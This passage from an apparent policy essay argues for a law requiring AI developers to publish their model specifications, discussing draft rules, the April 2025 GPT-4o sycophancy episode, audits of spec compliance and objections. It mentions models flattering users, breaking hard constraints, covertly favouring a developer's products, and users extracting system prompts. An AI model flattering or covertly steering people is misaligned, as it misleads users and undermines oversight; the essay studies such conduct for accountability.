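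6. It may withhold details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, if it publishes a reason and gives the regulator the full text.

The state could fine a developer for breaking these rules, but not for a model's misbehaviour alone. The duty in Rule 4 to list each change comes from Zhu's proposal for safety frameworks.

Suppose a developer's specification promises impartial advice, but a hidden instruction tells its chatbot to recommend the developer's own software to small businesses. Rule 1 requires the developer to publish the instruction, and rule 2 forbids the instruction unless the developer also announces an exception to the specification. Most companies would probably drop the instruction rather than disclose it, because small businesses would stop trusting the advice.

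The developer might instead write a specification that lets the model "take the company's legitimate interests into account". The instruction to favour its products would then arguably comply with the specification, so there would be no exception to announce. Rule 1 would still require the developer to publish the instruction, but only if it had been written down. If the developer trained the model on thousands of sample answers that all favoured its products, it might have no instruction to publish. A legislator could close this gap by requiring developers to disclose any deliberate preference for their own products, whatever the specification permits. Rodrigues and Stegemoller proposed the same approach for insider deals.

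Suppose a developer discovers that a certain phrasing gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent. The developer immediately tells the model to refuse a whole area of chemistry, including questions that the specification says it should answer. The draft allows this emergency change because it gives the developer four business days to publish the exception. Rule 6 lets the developer leave out the dangerous phrasing and still tell chemistry teachers why the model has stopped helping them.

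The EU code is less clear about such a case. If a deliberate change to a model requires an updated Model Report, the company must finish the update and a full risk assessment before releasing the change. A new refusal probably would not require an update, because it seldom makes a model more dangerous. But requiring paperwork before every change would sometimes delay an urgent repair, which is a good reason for the draft to provide for notice afterwards.

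In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became more sycophantic, contrary to the Model Spec. OpenAI noticed the conflict and withdrew the update. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the company blamed how it had weighted different feedback signals, but did not disclose more about how it evaluated the model's behaviour until much later.

OpenAI would have broken rule 2 only if it knew the update would make the model flatter people. Rule 5 would have required an announcement and a plan, and OpenAI supplied both voluntarily when it withdrew the update and explained it. The draft would therefore have changed little for OpenAI and would not have prevented the episode. It would matter more for a developer that decided to keep the flattery after seeing it increase the time people spent with its chatbot. That developer would have to either fix the model or announce that it had made an exception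 to its own rule.

If the law had also required developers to test each update against the specification before release, the tests might have caught GPT-4o's flattery, provided they checked for it. Such a requirement would regulate developers' conduct more directly than a publication mandate, and it would depend on tests that measure compliance with the specification reasonably well.

### Testing models against their specifications

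The best argument for applying a publication mandate to model specifications is that anyone with an account can ask a model questions and compare its answers with its specification. Shareholders, by contrast, cannot attend board meetings to see whether officers follow an ethics code. Researchers have already begun to use existing specifications.

Ahmed and colleagues carried out what they call the first systematic audit. They divided the three specifications into 118 separate statements and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write 20 test questions for each statement. They put the questions to 16 models from six developers and had other models judge whether the answers complied. In their main comparison, a developer's own model acted as the judge, which left the developer little ground to dispute the results. On average, Anthropic's models complied with Anthropic's document 82% of the time, OpenAI's with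 OpenAI's 76%, and Google's with the Sparrow rules 64%.

The researchers chose questions that would produce both good and bad answers, so these percentages do not measure how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. They are also not a fair ranking, since the three documents differ in difficulty and Google's current models were presumably not trained to follow rules for a 2022 research project.

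OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that its own tests measured compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. It has released the questions and method, so others can check the results. Models appear to have become more compliant, though newer versions do not always score higher than older ones.

*BMMS* (2026), which tested models under pressure on the rules that a specification marks as hard constraints, reports less favorable results. GPT-4o broke the Model Spec's hard constraints in 41.5% of tests, and the newer GPT-5.5 in 31.7%. The version of GPT-4o tested was sixteen months older than the text, which may explain some of its violations. But two models from other companies, with no connection to the Model Spec, broke the same rules in only 22.0% and 23.2% of tests. This shows that a company can publish a rule without getting its own models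 to follow it reliably, though the other companies' models may have done better because they are more cautious in general.

Tests also reveal faults in the specifications. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to choose between two values, and tested twelve models on them. Where the models disagreed strongly, they violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often. Many of these scenarios exposed principles that contradicted each other or were ambiguous. This supports Ball and Kokotajlo's claim that publication helps outsiders find mistakes, and gives developers a list of passages to rewrite. However, *Detecting Inconsistencies* points out that this method misses a flaw in the text if all the models happen to resolve it in the same way.

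Automated judges can apply rules too literally. Under one rule in the Model Spec, a model should try to prevent imminent harm, but give only generic advice and admit that it lacks expertise. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR because the explanation was too specific, although someone whose father had just collapsed would prefer that explanation to generic advice.

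A regulator shouldn't fine a developer for a model's score of 76%, because a low score could come from bad training, a badly written rule or a judge that misread the rule. Scores would be more useful for deciding when to ask questions. If a model breaks the same rule in most tests, the regulator could ask to see how the developer trained it, and under rule 5 the developer could no longer claim it didn't know about the problem.

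### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that a mandate would make specifications vaguer. Under other laws, precise promises already expose a company to more risk than vague ones. A developer might therefore replace "the model never claims to be human" with "the model communicates responsibly".

A specification offers some protection against this that an ethics code does not. Some developers use the text to train their models, as Chan notes, so emptying it would make it less useful to them. A developer could still keep a detailed text for training and publish a vague one, much as Anthropic and OpenAI now keep separate safety documents for regulators, so rule 1 covers the guidance that developers actually use. Limiting fines to deliberate departures also helps, because a developer that writes a precise rule in good faith isn't punished when its model sometimes breaks it. These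 protections are incomplete, since developers can convey a great deal to a model through sample answers without writing a rule.

Publication could also help people misuse a model. If a specification says that a model will discuss how toxins affect the body but not how to produce them, a reader learns which questions to disguise. But the same person could find that boundary by asking the model a few dozen questions, and users have extracted system prompts and even Anthropic's unpublished constitution from models. OpenAI has published its rules on dangerous information and has not had to withdraw them. Details of the filters that detect disguised requests are more sensitive, because an attacker who knew exactly how the filters work could evade them. Rule 6 lets developers keep those details from the public.

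Trade secrets are a weaker objection to publishing the main text of a specification. Two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have given up copyright in theirs and invited rivals to copy them, so they evidently think they lose little by doing so. Instructions for the people and models that grade answers are more valuable, because they record what a company has learned from expensive experiments. A regulator would have to decide which redactions of these instructions to accept, and a cautious one might accept too many. The RISE Act's limit on redactions, which bars a company from hiding anything related to safety, would be a sensible starting point.

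A final worry is that a legal duty to publish would stop firms from updating a document that needs frequent change. OpenAI released versions of its Model Spec in February, April, October and December 2025, and updated it again in August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) say that the August update clarified how models should treat teenagers and handle false premises, removed outdated guidance and made "a few other small changes". The draft would let OpenAI make all of these changes without permission but would require it to list the material ones individually.

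That would take OpenAI some extra hours, and the company already keeps old versions of its specification in a public repository where anyone can compare them. The burden would be heavier for a developer that adjusts its system prompts several times a week. A legislator could let that developer publish changes automatically in a dated changelog and require written explanations only for changes that affect what users can expect from the model.
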